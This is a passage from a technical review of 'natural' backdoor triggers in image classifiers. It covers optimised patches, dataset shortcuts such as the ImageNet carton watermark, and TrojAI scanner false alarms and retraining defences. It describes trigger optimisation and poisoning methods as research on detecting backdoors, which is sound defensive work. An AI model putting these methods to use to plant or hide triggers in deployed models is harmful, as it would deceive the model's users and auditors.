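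A more specialised method, which repeatedly searches for natural patches and trains the network to ignore them, did better. On one CIFAR-10 model, it cut the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy fell by only two points, to 91.04%. The success rate of colour filters fell much less, from 47.56% to 35.93%, so training against one type of trigger gives limited protection against others.

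Methods for removing planted backdoors hardly affected natural patches. One of them, fine-pruning, switches off the parts of the network that respond weakly to clean pictures, then briefly retrains the rest. The backdoor is assumed to be in the parts that are switched off. New searches on the pruned models found patches that worked as well as those found before pruning. Tao, Cheng and colleagues argue that natural triggers depend on features the network learned from its normal training data, which a repair is meant to preserve.

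Lukas and Kerschbaum use this difference to detect backdoors. Their scanner repairs a copy of the suspect model and looks for triggers that affect the original more than the copy. Natural triggers should affect both about equally, while a planted one should stop working in the copy. The method depends on the repair removing the backdoor, but the fine-pruning result supports the assumption that natural triggers survive repair.

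### The TrojAI patch experiment

The organisers of TrojAI noticed that scanners in the programme reported some clean models as poisoned, and suspected that these models might respond to patches much like the planted ones. They tested this on the models from Round 11, the last round with image classifiers. These models recognise artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs. For some of the poisoned models, the trigger is a coloured polygon on the sign, and for others it is a filter over the whole picture.

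The organisers optimised patches of three sizes in each of two positions:

- In the background, they put a square in the top right corner, with sides of 48, 32 or 16 pixels. The pictures are 256 by 256 pixels, so the squares cover about 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.4%.
- On the sign, the patch covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of the sign's area. The smallest of these matches the planted polygons.

Each search picked a victim class at random and tried to make the model misclassify pictures from that class, preferably all as the same wrong class. The organisers repeated every search five times from different starting points, on both clean and poisoned models. They also adapted the programme's image generator so that pictures with a patch went through essentially the same processing as the training pictures.

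The largest background squares almost always worked. The organisers think the model treats a patch of this size as the main sign in the picture, which fits Brown and colleagues' idea about prominence. The 32-pixel squares worked slightly less often, and their success rate varied more between models. With 16-pixel squares the typical success rate fell below 20%, although it stayed high for a few models. Patches on the sign also became less effective and less consistent as they shrank, but even the smallest worked better on average than the 16-pixel background squares.

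The same experiment tested the black, noise and unfamiliar-sign patches described earlier. When placed in the background, only the unfamiliar sign had any effect, and it was far weaker than that of an optimised patch.

Clean and poisoned models gave similar results overall, though the poisoned ones were slightly harder to fool on average. However, a group of unusually successful small and medium patches on the sign appeared only on poisoned models. The organisers examined the small patches with success rates above 80% and found that many reproduced the backdoor. When a planted trigger also affected the victim class, 73% of the patches sent the pictures to that trigger's target class, and most of these patches looked like the original polygon. When no planted trigger affected the victim class, 18% still sent the pictures to some planted trigger's target class.

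The organisers then excluded every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, and the difference between clean and poisoned models largely disappeared. They conclude that, apart from rediscovered backdoors, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while TrojAI's planted triggers work almost 100% of the time.

The supposed 80% ceiling for natural patches is hard to reconcile with the 18% figure. If the 18% refers only to patches above 80%, the other 82% exceeded the ceiling with no connection to a planted trigger. Either the percentage also covers weaker patches, or some natural patches on poisoned models did exceed the ceiling. The result for clean models does not have this problem, because clean models had no group of unusually strong patches.

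### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tao, Cheng and colleagues describe natural triggers as just as dangerous as planted ones, while the TrojAI organisers regard planted triggers as effectively a different class of attack. The two groups' measurements differ less than their conclusions do. The VGG16 patch covers 0.9% of the picture, which puts it between the 16-pixel and 32-pixel background squares in size, and the 32-pixel squares also worked well on many TrojAI models. The main difference is between these patches and the small ones on the sign, which are the only ones the organisers count as resembling a planted trigger.

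Size alone probably does not explain why those patches were weaker. If a sign filled a quarter of the picture, a patch on 5–15% of the sign would cover about 1% to 4% of the picture, at least as much as the VGG16 patch. The two searches also differed in where they could place the changes. Tao, Cheng and colleagues limited the number of changed pixels but let the search choose their location, while the TrojAI patches had to be on the sign or in one corner, even if the model was more sensitive elsewhere.

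The TrojAI patches also had to work under harder conditions. The programme's image generator places signs at random on different backgrounds and adds effects such as rain and fog, so a patch that relied on exact pixel values would often fail. Tao, Cheng and colleagues stamped their patches directly onto finished pictures. The Round 11 models had also been adversarially trained, at varying strengths, whereas most of the downloaded models had not.

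Using class-specific rather than universal triggers should have favoured TrojAI, because its patches had to flip only one class of pictures and could send them to whichever class was easiest. A universal patch has to send pictures of every class to one chosen target. But Tao, Cheng and colleagues report the best of several targets for each CIFAR-10 model, while the TrojAI organisers chose the victim class at random and relied mainly on the median of five runs. Neither study applied the other's procedure to its own models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

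The gap between an 80% and a 100% success rate matters only if a scanner requires near-perfect triggers. Neural Cleanse does, with a threshold of 99%. The VGG16 patch has a success rate of about 94%, so it would have to be larger to meet that threshold, and might then no longer look suspiciously small. A scanner with a threshold of 80% or 90% would accept the patch at its current size, which makes a false alarm more likely.

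Even a strict requirement doesn't completely separate natural triggers from planted ones. On one of the clean CIFAR-10 models, a class-specific patch flipped 98.70% of the victim class. TrojAI's organisers designed their planted triggers to be very reliable, but an attacker willing to accept a trigger that works four times out of five could plant one no stronger than many natural patches.

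## Dataset shortcuts that act as triggers

Many of the natural triggers that researchers find by optimisation look like random pixels, which gives little idea of their source. A few clearly come from an incidental feature that often appears in the training pictures of one class. Adding that feature to other pictures pushes the model towards the class. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) instead defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but not under the conditions in which people later use the model.

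Models that rely on shortcuts are sometimes called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see one.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training lowers the loss on labelled pictures, and the loss is the same whether a network recognises a cardboard box or a watermark that usually appears with cardboard boxes. The last layer of a typical classifier can use either cue, because it computes a score for each class by adding up the features that earlier layers detected, each multiplied by a weight. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

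Suppose that one feature, h, is 1 if the picture has a watermark and 0 if it doesn't, and that w is the weight of this feature in the score for class t. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each training step changes w in proportion to

E[h·(1[y = t] − p)]

Here 1[y = t] is 1 for pictures labelled t and 0 for all others, and p is the probability the model currently gives to t. Only watermarked pictures affect the weight, because h is 0 for the rest. The weight grows as long as class t is more common among the watermarked pictures than the model's probabilities imply. If 90% of the watermarked training pictures show cartons, the weight settles only when the model gives "carton" an average probability of 90% on those pictures.

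The same weight then applies to every picture. If the watermark affects nothing else, adding it raises the score for "carton" by w and multiplies the odds of "carton" against any other class by e^w. With w = 3, the odds rise about twentyfold. That changes the prediction if the odds were ten to one against "carton", but not if they were a million to one. A shortcut can therefore influence many predictions and still be a poor trigger.

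A network may not use a feature that correlates with a class in its training data. If it already recognises cartons by their shape, it assigns watermarked cartons a high probability of being cartons, and the watermark can raise that probability only slightly. Testing whether a shortcut is a trigger requires adding it to images of other objects and checking which class the model predicts.

The link between shortcuts and triggers is especially close in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021), which describes a way to make a dataset less useful for training. It prints the number of the correct class on every picture in handwritten digits, so that a network can reach high accuracy by reading the digits. If M is 1 on the digits and 0 elsewhere, and α is their opacity, the altered picture is

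x′ = α·M + (1 − α)·M·x + (1 − M)·x = (1 − αM)·x + αM

This is the stamping formula from Neural Cleanse with a mask of αM and a white pattern. The digits come with correct labels, unlike the yellow square on the stop signs, but the network still learns from them to connect a stamped mark with a class.

Inspecting the training data is not enough, in general, to identify shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a result by Lin and colleagues that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable. Researchers therefore edit images without changing the correct label, for instance by replacing the background or removing a watermark.

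### The carton watermark

The best-documented case is the "carton" class in ImageNet. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training pictures in this class have Chinese characters across the middle, which name a carton factory or someone to contact there. They suspect the pattern was already present in pictures on the web. As far as anyone knows, nobody put it there to influence a classifier, so a network trained normally on these pictures is a clean model.

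Two early findings suggested that networks use the watermark. First, maps of the image regions that most influenced ResNet-50 highlighted the characters, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the same reliance on the watermark in the VGG16 network from the PyTorch website. Second, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 48% of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, none of which has the watermark, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

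Neither observation shows how the watermark affects pictures of other things. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a semi-transparent line of Chinese text to the centre of every validation picture. The line repeated the word for "shortcut" three times, because they had found that the text did not need to match the text in the training pictures. The table gives their results for five models.

| Model | Accuracy, plain pictures | Accuracy, watermarked | Average probability of "carton", plain | Average probability of "carton", watermarked | Gain in accuracy on real cartons |
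|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | 0.07% | 7.63% | 40 points |
| RegNet, a larger convolutional network | 80.8% | 66.7% | 0.09% | 3.83% | 32 points |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.9% | 67.2% | 0.09% | 1.29% | 34 points |
| ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer | 79.6% | 73.4% | 0.08% | 0.90% | 34 points |
| CLIP, with no extra training on ImageNet | 76.5% | 72.1% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 12 points |

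The watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" about a hundredfold, to 7.63%, and changed at least one prediction from goldfish to carton. It clearly affects predictions on other classes, but it is a weak universal trigger. With an average of 7.63%, no more than about 15% of the pictures can have a "carton" probability of 50% or higher. The attack success rate may be somewhat higher than 15%, because a class can win with less than half of the probability, but it is almost certainly far below the 94% of the optimised patch for VGG16.

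The watermark may work much better as a class-specific trigger. By the reasoning above, it should be most effective on images that the model already scores as slightly carton-like, and the averages in the table don't show such differences between classes.

A model can use a shortcut that hardly works as a trigger. The watermark helped CLIP recognise real cartons, but barely changed the probability of "carton" for pictures in general. A version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures, behaved much the same way. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, so collecting more pictures from the web does not necessarily remove the correlation.

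ResNet-50 lost almost 27 points of accuracy, far more than the increase in "carton" can explain. Some of the loss may come from characters covering the object, and some from other classes that also respond to them. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for such classes in 20 ImageNet networks. They added seven random characters at a random position to each of 998 pictures, using Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. For each class, they estimated how often a picture with the characters would get a higher score than one without. For a class that ignores the text, the estimate would be about 50%.

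Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, and the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Latin letters mainly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where one would expect text. Book jackets do carry text, but a network that connects Chinese characters with brooms has probably learned an accident of the dataset. Covering the object does not seem to be the main cause, since the other scripts cover it too.

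Up to 285 of GoogLeNet's 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters, though the characters made some of these classes less likely. The characters are not necessarily a trigger even for the classes they make more likely, because a class's score can rise on every picture without ever becoming the highest.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor scanner would detect the watermark. In Bykov and colleagues' pictures, seven Chinese characters at the font size they used would occupy a strip of about 210 by 30 pixels, or an eighth of the picture, though the strokes fill only part of the strip. Most planted triggers are smaller. But trigger inversion often shows that a fragment of a planted trigger is enough to cause the misclassification, and a fragment of a watermark might be enough too. Neither of the two watermark studies tested this with a scanner.

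### Horses and glasses

PASCAL VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs, has a similar problem with horses. Its creators gathered the pictures automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse pictures include a copyright notice. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the winning method in the PASCAL VOC competition often relied on context like this notice instead of the object itself. Researchers discovered this by mapping the pixels that contributed to the model's answers. These maps show that the notice helped the model recognise horses, but not how the model would classify a picture of a car with the notice pasted onto it.

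*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) puts the share of watermarked horse pictures at 15–20% and recreates the problem in a smaller experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell ImageNet's horses from its zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, or 5% of all the training pictures. In one example, altering the watermark was enough to change the network's answer from "horse" to "zebra". So a shortcut can matter even if most pictures of the class lack it. However, this test doesn't show that the watermark can act as a trigger, because a trigger would have to change the answer to "horse" when someone adds it to a zebra picture.

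The more recent *SwordBench* (2026) did add the wrong mark. The researchers trained classifiers for ten ImageNet classes on top of three current image models (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP) and watermarked each training picture with text for its own class. They then selected pairs in which the text for another class, such as "church", caused a significant drop in accuracy. This confirms that a mark learned with correct labels can mislead a modern model on other classes. It is weak evidence of how common such triggers are in clean models, because the researchers created the correlation themselves and picked the pairs with a large effect.

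Tao, Shen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a face-recognition dataset in which one person always wears a unique pair of glasses. They suggest that the glasses may become a trigger that makes the model identify other people as that person. This is plausible because only that person wears the glasses in the training pictures, so training never penalises the network for relying on them. But the network may recognise the face so well that it hardly uses the glasses. Only a test with the glasses on other people's faces could settle this, and the researchers do not report one.

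### Triggers that work on several models

Tao, Cheng and colleagues believe that most natural triggers, including those that look like noise, come from the training data. They suspect that networks learn low-level features, such as colours or fine textures, that happen to correlate with a class in the dataset. If so, networks of different designs trained on the same images should share triggers.

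To test this, they took eight CIFAR-10 networks from one public collection. They used 100 pictures to optimise four triggers that worked on three of the networks at once (VGG13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet). Two of the triggers were patches. One made the networks classify pictures of every class as "cat", and the other did this only to pictures of dogs. The other two triggers had the same targets but changed the overall colour and texture of the picture.

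Most of these triggers had success rates above 70% on the five networks not used in the search. The universal colour-and-texture trigger was the weakest, flipping only about half of the test pictures on three of those networks. Random guessing would give 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

A second experiment used three models, each trained on a random 80% of the training images, and optimised a patch for each one. The patches succeeded 92–95% of the time on their own models and 81–96% on the other two. All three patches were mostly blue.

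These results show that natural triggers are not just quirks of a single network, but they are weaker evidence that dataset shortcuts cause the triggers. Adversarial patterns also transfer between networks, as the universal perturbation for VGG-19 did, and this could have several causes. The eight CIFAR-10 networks share their training pictures, but they are also all convolutional networks trained by similar methods, which may give them similar weaknesses. Optimising on three networks at once also favours triggers that transfer, since a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one network would fail on the other two.

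Training models on random 80% subsets of the data does not settle the question, because any two subsets share about four-fifths of their pictures. Even the pictures that differ come from the same collection and would contain the same accidental correlations.

Transfer also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a real feature of the class. A patch that looks like a cat's eye should work on any network that has learned what cats look like. The training data would be the cause there too, but it wouldn't be flawed. Showing that blue is a shortcut would require checking that it predicts the target label in the training pictures, changing those pictures so that it no longer does, retraining the network, and seeing whether the patch stops working. Tao, Cheng and colleagues did not report such a test. The evidence for the carton watermark is stronger on this point because researchers found the characters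 in the training pictures.

Other experiments by Tao, Cheng and colleagues show that the data is not the only influence. Triggers optimised on two VGG networks worked well on other VGG networks but, except for one class-specific patch, much less well on other designs. When they retrained ResNet-18 with smaller batches, so that it processed fewer pictures at each training step, the success rates of earlier triggers fell by around 20%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training made little difference. The vision transformer's resistance to triggers from ResNet-50 also suggests an influence beyond the data, since both networks were trained on the same dataset. The researchers conclude that the dataset is the main cause, which is reasonable for the convolutional networks they tested, but their experiments cannot show how much of its influence comes from shortcuts.

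### The TrojAI causal score

The organisers of TrojAI tried to measure a model's dependence on shortcuts without searching for triggers. Reese and colleagues describe a score based on how the error rate changes when one attribute of the picture changes and the class stays the same. Let Y be the correct class, Z an attribute such as the time of day, and M a variable that is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of changing the attribute from z′ to z for pictures of class y is

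E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

The expression do(Z = z) means setting the attribute Z to z, as Li and colleagues did when they added the watermark. The organisers cannot retake a photograph of a military base at a different hour, so they compare existing pictures that have different values of Z. This comparison is equivalent to setting Z only if the two groups do not differ in any other way that affects the errors. The organisers assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

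They then ask whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the model makes m errors on n pictures with the first value and m′ errors on n′ pictures with the second. The error rates are p = m/n and p′ = m′/n′, and the combined rate is p* = (m + m′)/(n + n′). The score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p*·(1 − p*)·(1/n + 1/n′))

S is a z-score, which expresses the difference in error rates in units of the variation expected by chance. With 200 pictures in each group and error rates of 40% and 25%, S is about 3.2. With 20 pictures in each group and the same error rates, S is about 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The organisers require at least five errors and five correct answers in each group. A model's overall score is its largest S over all attributes, changes and classes.

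The organisers tried the method on a vision transformer that classified satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of facility, such as airports and hospitals, with 67% accuracy. The pictures came from Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million images from more than 200 countries. It records the time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone of each picture. The organisers divided the pictures in many ways and kept the division with the most extreme score. For military facilities, the most extreme scores were −14.3 for the hour from eight to nine in the morning and −15.5 for map zones 36 to 40, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere.

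Scores this extreme are not due to chance, even after a search through hundreds of time windows. But a z-score also grows with the number of pictures, so it does not measure the effect's size. With 20,000 pictures in each group, the error rates from the example above would give a score of about 32.

The bigger problem is that the two groups contain different facilities. Zones 36 to 40 run from 30 to 60 degrees east, and military bases there may look different from those elsewhere. The time-of-day result could be the same effect, because many imaging satellites pass over every place at roughly the same local time. If the recorded hours are in universal time, the hour largely indicates the longitude. Adding a watermark to a picture avoids this problem because everything else in the picture stays the same.

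The organisers developed the score to explain false alarms. They proposed calculating it for many clean models and checking whether scanners flag high-scoring models more often. To get a wide range of scores, they suggested training some models on data with deliberately strengthened correlations, such as more soccer fields next to schools. They left this for future work, so the satellite experiment does not show that shortcuts make scanners report clean models as poisoned.

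### Retraining against natural triggers

If natural triggers come from features the network has learned, further training might teach it to ignore those features. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu et al., 2022) proposes a method for this called MOTH. The paper defines the distance from one class to another as the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model mistake the first for the second. In a clean ImageNet model, a trigger of about 14 by 14 pixels made the model classify turtles as birds, while making it classify dogs as cats took a larger one. Since dogs look much more like cats than turtles look like birds, the model was presumably relying on something other than the similarities people see.

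MOTH repeatedly picks a pair of classes and searches for the smallest trigger in each direction. It stamps these triggers onto training pictures, keeps the correct labels and trains the model a little further. A model with many classes has too many pairs to treat equally, so MOTH concentrates on those whose distance seems likely to grow most. Across five datasets, the distances grew by an average of 178%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. In the examples, the triggers that remained showed recognisable parts of the target class, such as the whole body of a bird.

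Tao, Cheng and colleagues used an adapted version of MOTH for the retraining described earlier, which made patches much less effective on a CIFAR-10 model. They also trained a second version of the model against changes of colour and style. The table gives the success rates of various natural triggers on the original model and both retrained ones.

| | Original model | Trained against patches | Trained against colour and style changes |
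|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch whose position and pattern depend on the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Pixel changes that a separate network designs for each picture | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Half of another picture | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
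| Sunrise-like style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Training against colour and style changes stopped the colour filter completely, but fixed patches still succeeded 82% of the time. Neither kind of training affected the half-picture triggers of the composite attack. A classifier could hardly learn to ignore those triggers without misclassifying ordinary pictures. Tao, Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2022 preprint that hardening can remove the natural triggers they studied. In the published version, they write only that it might remove them to some extent, which fits the table better.

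Even so, retraining against patches works far better than fine-pruning, which left natural patches as effective as before. Tao, Cheng and colleagues got similarly poor results from two other methods designed to repair planted backdoors.

Removing the features that respond to a known shortcut can make a network less sensitive to it. Bykov and colleagues kept the earlier layers of DenseNet-161, an ImageNet network, and trained a new last layer to recognise the 256 classes of a different dataset. The new classes could inherit the old network's sensitivity to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most strongly to the characters reduced this sensitivity considerably, and up to 10% could be left out without a significant loss of accuracy. This method needs a list of known shortcuts, while MOTH searches for any trigger that works.

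Removing one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. Researchers have trained ResNet-50 on pictures with artificially altered textures to make it depend less on texture. Li and colleagues found that the carton watermark raised that network's accuracy on real cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50. In Tao, Cheng and colleagues' table, none of the other triggers became more successful after retraining, but the table covers only one model and a few types of trigger.

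Retraining helps backdoor scanning mainly by making clean classes need larger triggers, so a small planted one stands out more. Tao, Liu and colleagues report that MOTH reduced one scanner's false positives by 81.25%. They suggest that model makers publish the resulting class distances along with the model. The maker would have to do the retraining, because MOTH also reduced the success rate of planted triggers from almost 100% to about 1%. A buyer who retrained a suspicious model before scanning it might make it safer, but would destroy the evidence of tampering.

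## How often scanners flag clean models

A natural trigger causes a false alarm only if a scanner finds it and treats it as planted. Measuring how often this happens takes many models whose history is known, and early studies of scanners had few. Neural Cleanse's first results, for example, included only five different clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have a one-in-three chance of flagging none of those five. The TrojAI competition provided hundreds of clean models and hundreds of poisoned ones made in the same way.

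### The TrojAI image rounds

TrojAI ran in rounds, and the first four were all about image classifiers. For each of these, the organisers published a training set of at least 1,000 models, each labelled clean or poisoned, and kept back a test set. According to *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), the test sets had 100 models in round 1, 144 in round 2 and 288 in each of rounds 3 and 4. Teams submitted their scanners as finished programs, which NIST ran on its own computers without network access, so nobody could examine the test models by hand. In round 2 a scanner had 24 hours for all 144 models, or ten minutes per model.

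The round 2 training set described in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* has 1,104 models in 22 network designs. Half of the models are poisoned. Each model recognises 5 to 25 artificial traffic signs, drawn from a pool of 600 and pasted onto photographs of roads. The planted trigger is either a coloured polygon on the sign or a filter over the whole picture, and it affects one class, two classes or all of them. Every model classifies more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly. The scanner receives the model and 10 to 20 clean pictures of each class.

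Because of a software bug, four round 1 models are labelled as poisoned but contain no trigger, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*. If a scanner flagged one of them, the false alarm would be counted as a correct detection. Four models out of 1,000 hardly affect the overall results, though.

### ABS before any filtering

Liu and colleagues ran ABS on the training sets of rounds 2 to 4 to count the natural triggers that their own method, which screens ABS's results, would have to remove. ABS first examines the network's internal units to identify classes that a backdoor might target. It then searches for a patch, within a fixed size limit, that makes the network classify the available pictures of one class as another. If it finds even one such patch, it reports the model as poisoned. For filter triggers, ABS searches for a transformation of the whole picture instead of a patch.

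The table shows the results without filtering out natural triggers. The last row covers ordinary ImageNet classifiers from the PyTorch collection and seven poisoned ones.

| Models | Type of trigger | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Polygon | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 39% |
| Round 2 | Filter | 260 of 276 | 293 of 552 | 53% |
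| Round 3 | Polygon | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 | 41% |
| Round 3 | Filter | 213 of 252 | 334 of 504 | 66% |
| Round 4 | Polygon | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 | 70% |
| Round 4 | Filter | 331 of 361 | 376 of 504 | 75% |
| ImageNet | Patch | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 41% |

ABS found most of the planted triggers, but it also flagged many clean models. In the round 4 polygon test, only 137 of the 492 models it flagged were poisoned. Its verdicts were right for 44% of the models, while calling every model clean would have been right for 78%. A real user who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect has to run both searches, and so would do even worse than the results in any single row. In round 2, running both would flag at least 293 of the 552 clean models.

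The ImageNet result matters because those models don't involve artificial traffic signs. The sample has only 17 models, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The ten models that passed may well have natural triggers too, since Tao, Cheng and colleagues found strong ones in nearly all the models they drew from the same collection.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would miss few planted triggers and produce many natural ones, so these counts don't show ABS at its best. But ABS alone also did poorly on the competition's hidden test sets. One of the competition's measures was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a scanner gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. ABS alone had an AUC of 0.736 in round 2, 0.822 in round 3 and 0.549 in round 4. The AUC doesn't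 depend on the cut-off between clean and poisoned, so a stricter cut-off on the same scores would not have improved the round 4 figure.

Other scanners had the same problem. Among the round 2 models, Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552 clean ones (60%) and only about two-thirds of those poisoned with a polygon trigger, so its "poisoned" verdict was very weak evidence of a backdoor in these models. A search method from a team at the research institute SRI International flagged 272 of the clean models (49%).

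### Why the counts are so high

Scanners raise many more false alarms when they accept larger triggers. Liu and colleagues measured planted polygons of 85 to 3,200 pixels in the round 2 models, or roughly 0.2% to 6% of a 224-by-224 picture. To find the largest polygons in full, a scanner needs a limit of 3,200 pixels. At that limit, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. At a limit of 900 pixels, it flagged the 218 shown in the table. It still caught 92% of the polygon backdoors, probably in part because a fragment of a large trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

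The same thing happened outside TrojAI. Liu and colleagues set the limit to 4,000 pixels, about 8% of a standard picture, to look for an attack on ImageNet models that needs triggers of 60 by 60 pixels. ABS then flagged 16 of the 17 clean ImageNet models, compared with 7 in the table. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 600 pixels out of 1,024, it flagged all 20 clean models. The CIFAR-10 result is no more surprising than the success of the half-picture triggers in the composite attack, since a patch that large has room to show another object. A patch covering 8% of the picture has much less room, although one of the natural triggers found at the 4,000-pixel limit does resemble the target class, a pair of jeans.

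Similar classes, such as the two blue octagons described earlier, cause false alarms even when the limit is low, because a trigger no larger than the symbol that distinguishes them is enough. One such pair can make a whole model look poisoned. Lowering the limit further doesn't solve this problem, because the scanner would then miss some planted polygons that are just as small. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with individual models, so it is unclear how many of the 218 false alarms come from look-alike signs.

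If look-alike signs were the main cause, models with more classes should set off more false alarms, because they have more pairs of signs. The competition results do not clearly show this pattern. Reese and colleagues examined how the accuracy of the better scanners varied with the number of classes. In Round 4, one team seemed to have more trouble with few classes and another with many. In Round 11, the scanners correctly classified 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. But these figures combine clean and poisoned models, so better detection of backdoors could hide an increase in false alarms.

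A scanner with very few clean pictures can also find triggers that hardly work on other pictures. In round 4, the organisers provided only 2 to 5 clean pictures per class instead of 10 to 20. A patch that flips half of all pictures of a class has a 25% chance of flipping both of two randomly chosen pictures, but only a 0.1% chance of flipping all of ten. The search raises these chances because it adjusts the patch to the pictures it has. Liu and colleagues attribute ABS's highest rate of false alarms, which came in round 4, to this. The size limit can't explain the increase from round 3, since they had lowered it from 1,600 to 1,200 pixels.

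The number of flagged clean models is therefore not a count of natural triggers. Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the clean round 2 models have natural backdoors that are hard to tell from planted ones, which matches the 218 models that ABS flagged. The estimate is reasonable for round 2, where each trigger had to work on at least ten pictures. The corresponding 70% for round 4 probably includes many models whose patches would fail on new pictures and so would not be natural triggers.

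Reese and colleagues blame ordinary misclassification for many of the programme's false alarms. It probably caused few of those in round 2, because the models in that round are more than 99% accurate. However, a model with 25 equally common classes can be 99% accurate overall and still misclassify a quarter of the images in one class.

### Clean models that fooled several teams

Reese and colleagues also looked for clean models that several teams' scanners got wrong. For each round, they took every team's best submission if it met a minimum standard, and counted a model as flagged if the scanner gave it more than a 50% probability of being poisoned. They then selected the clean models that at least half of the teams had flagged.

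There were few of these misjudged models. In the image rounds, they made up:

- 7 of 50 clean test models in round 1 (14%)
- 2 of 72 in round 2 (3%)
- 11 of 144 in round 3 (8%)
- 6 of 144 in round 4 (4%)
- 1 of 108 in Round 11 (1%)

The contrast with ABS is greatest in round 4, where ABS's polygon search flagged 70% of the clean training models. The test models came from the same generator as the training models, so a difference between the two sets is unlikely to explain the contrast.

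Much of the gap comes from counting only models that at least half of the teams got wrong. Suppose five teams each flag 20% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent. Three or more of them would then be wrong about only 6% of the models. If exactly two of the five teams flagged each clean model, every team could flag 40% of the clean models, yet none would count as misjudged. The low shares therefore show that most of the good scanners flagged few of the same clean models, but not that any particular scanner had a low false-positive rate.

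The scanners were also much better than unfiltered ABS. Teams could tune them on about a thousand labelled models from the same generator, and the analysis used only each team's best result on the test set. Tuning made a large difference for the SRI team, whose search alone flagged 49% of clean round 2 models. When the team passed the search results to a classifier trained on 800 labelled models, the system flagged only 17 of 158 other clean models (11%) and still caught 82% of the poisoned ones. Someone scanning a single downloaded model rarely has hundreds of similar models with known histories, so 11% is a poor guide to the error rate they should expect.

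Liu and colleagues' own entry improved similarly. The competition's main score was cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the scanner gave to the correct verdict. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every model scores about 0.69. On the round 2 test set, ABS alone scored 0.685, almost the same as guessing, but with the filter for natural triggers it scored 0.324, the best result of the round. Scanners therefore misjudged few models in round 2 partly because teams had learned to discard natural triggers, so the low number is not evidence that such triggers were rare.

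Reese and colleagues also did not establish that the misjudged models contained natural triggers. They call the models candidates and say that confirmation would need further work. They concluded from their patch experiment, described earlier, that natural triggers did not seem to interfere with the competition's measurements. But that experiment used models from Round 11, which had just one misjudged clean model and was therefore the image round least likely to show such interference. The conclusion may be right for Round 11, but little can be inferred from it about Round 2, where false alarms were serious enough to prompt a change in the competition.

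### Does adversarial training reduce false alarms?

In *Round 3 is Now Live!*, Kulp-McDowall (2020) told the teams that the organisers were moving straight to round 3, partly because of concerns about false positives in the round 2 data. The organisers kept the same design for the new models but added adversarial training.

For NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the organisers used two adversarial training methods. One builds each adversarial example in 2 to 16 small steps, and the other is faster. They changed each pixel by at most 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, and attacked either 10% or 30% of the training batches. They varied these settings to find out how adversarial training affects backdoor detection.

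Liu and colleagues say that adversarial training was meant to increase the distance between classes and so suppress natural triggers. Reese and colleagues give two different explanations. One chapter says that the organisers needed models robust to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out. Another says that adversarial training was meant to help training converge and that any connection with backdoor detection was unintentional. The first of these two explanations fits the 2020 announcement better.

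ABS flagged 39% of clean models in the round 2 polygon search, which had a size limit of 900 pixels, and 41% in round 3, after Liu and colleagues had raised the limit to 1,600. At the same limit, it flagged a smaller share of clean models in round 3. Its AUC on the hidden test sets also rose, from 0.736 to 0.822. Apart from the adversarial training added in round 3, the two rounds shared a design, so this is fairly good evidence that such training reduces false alarms from patches.

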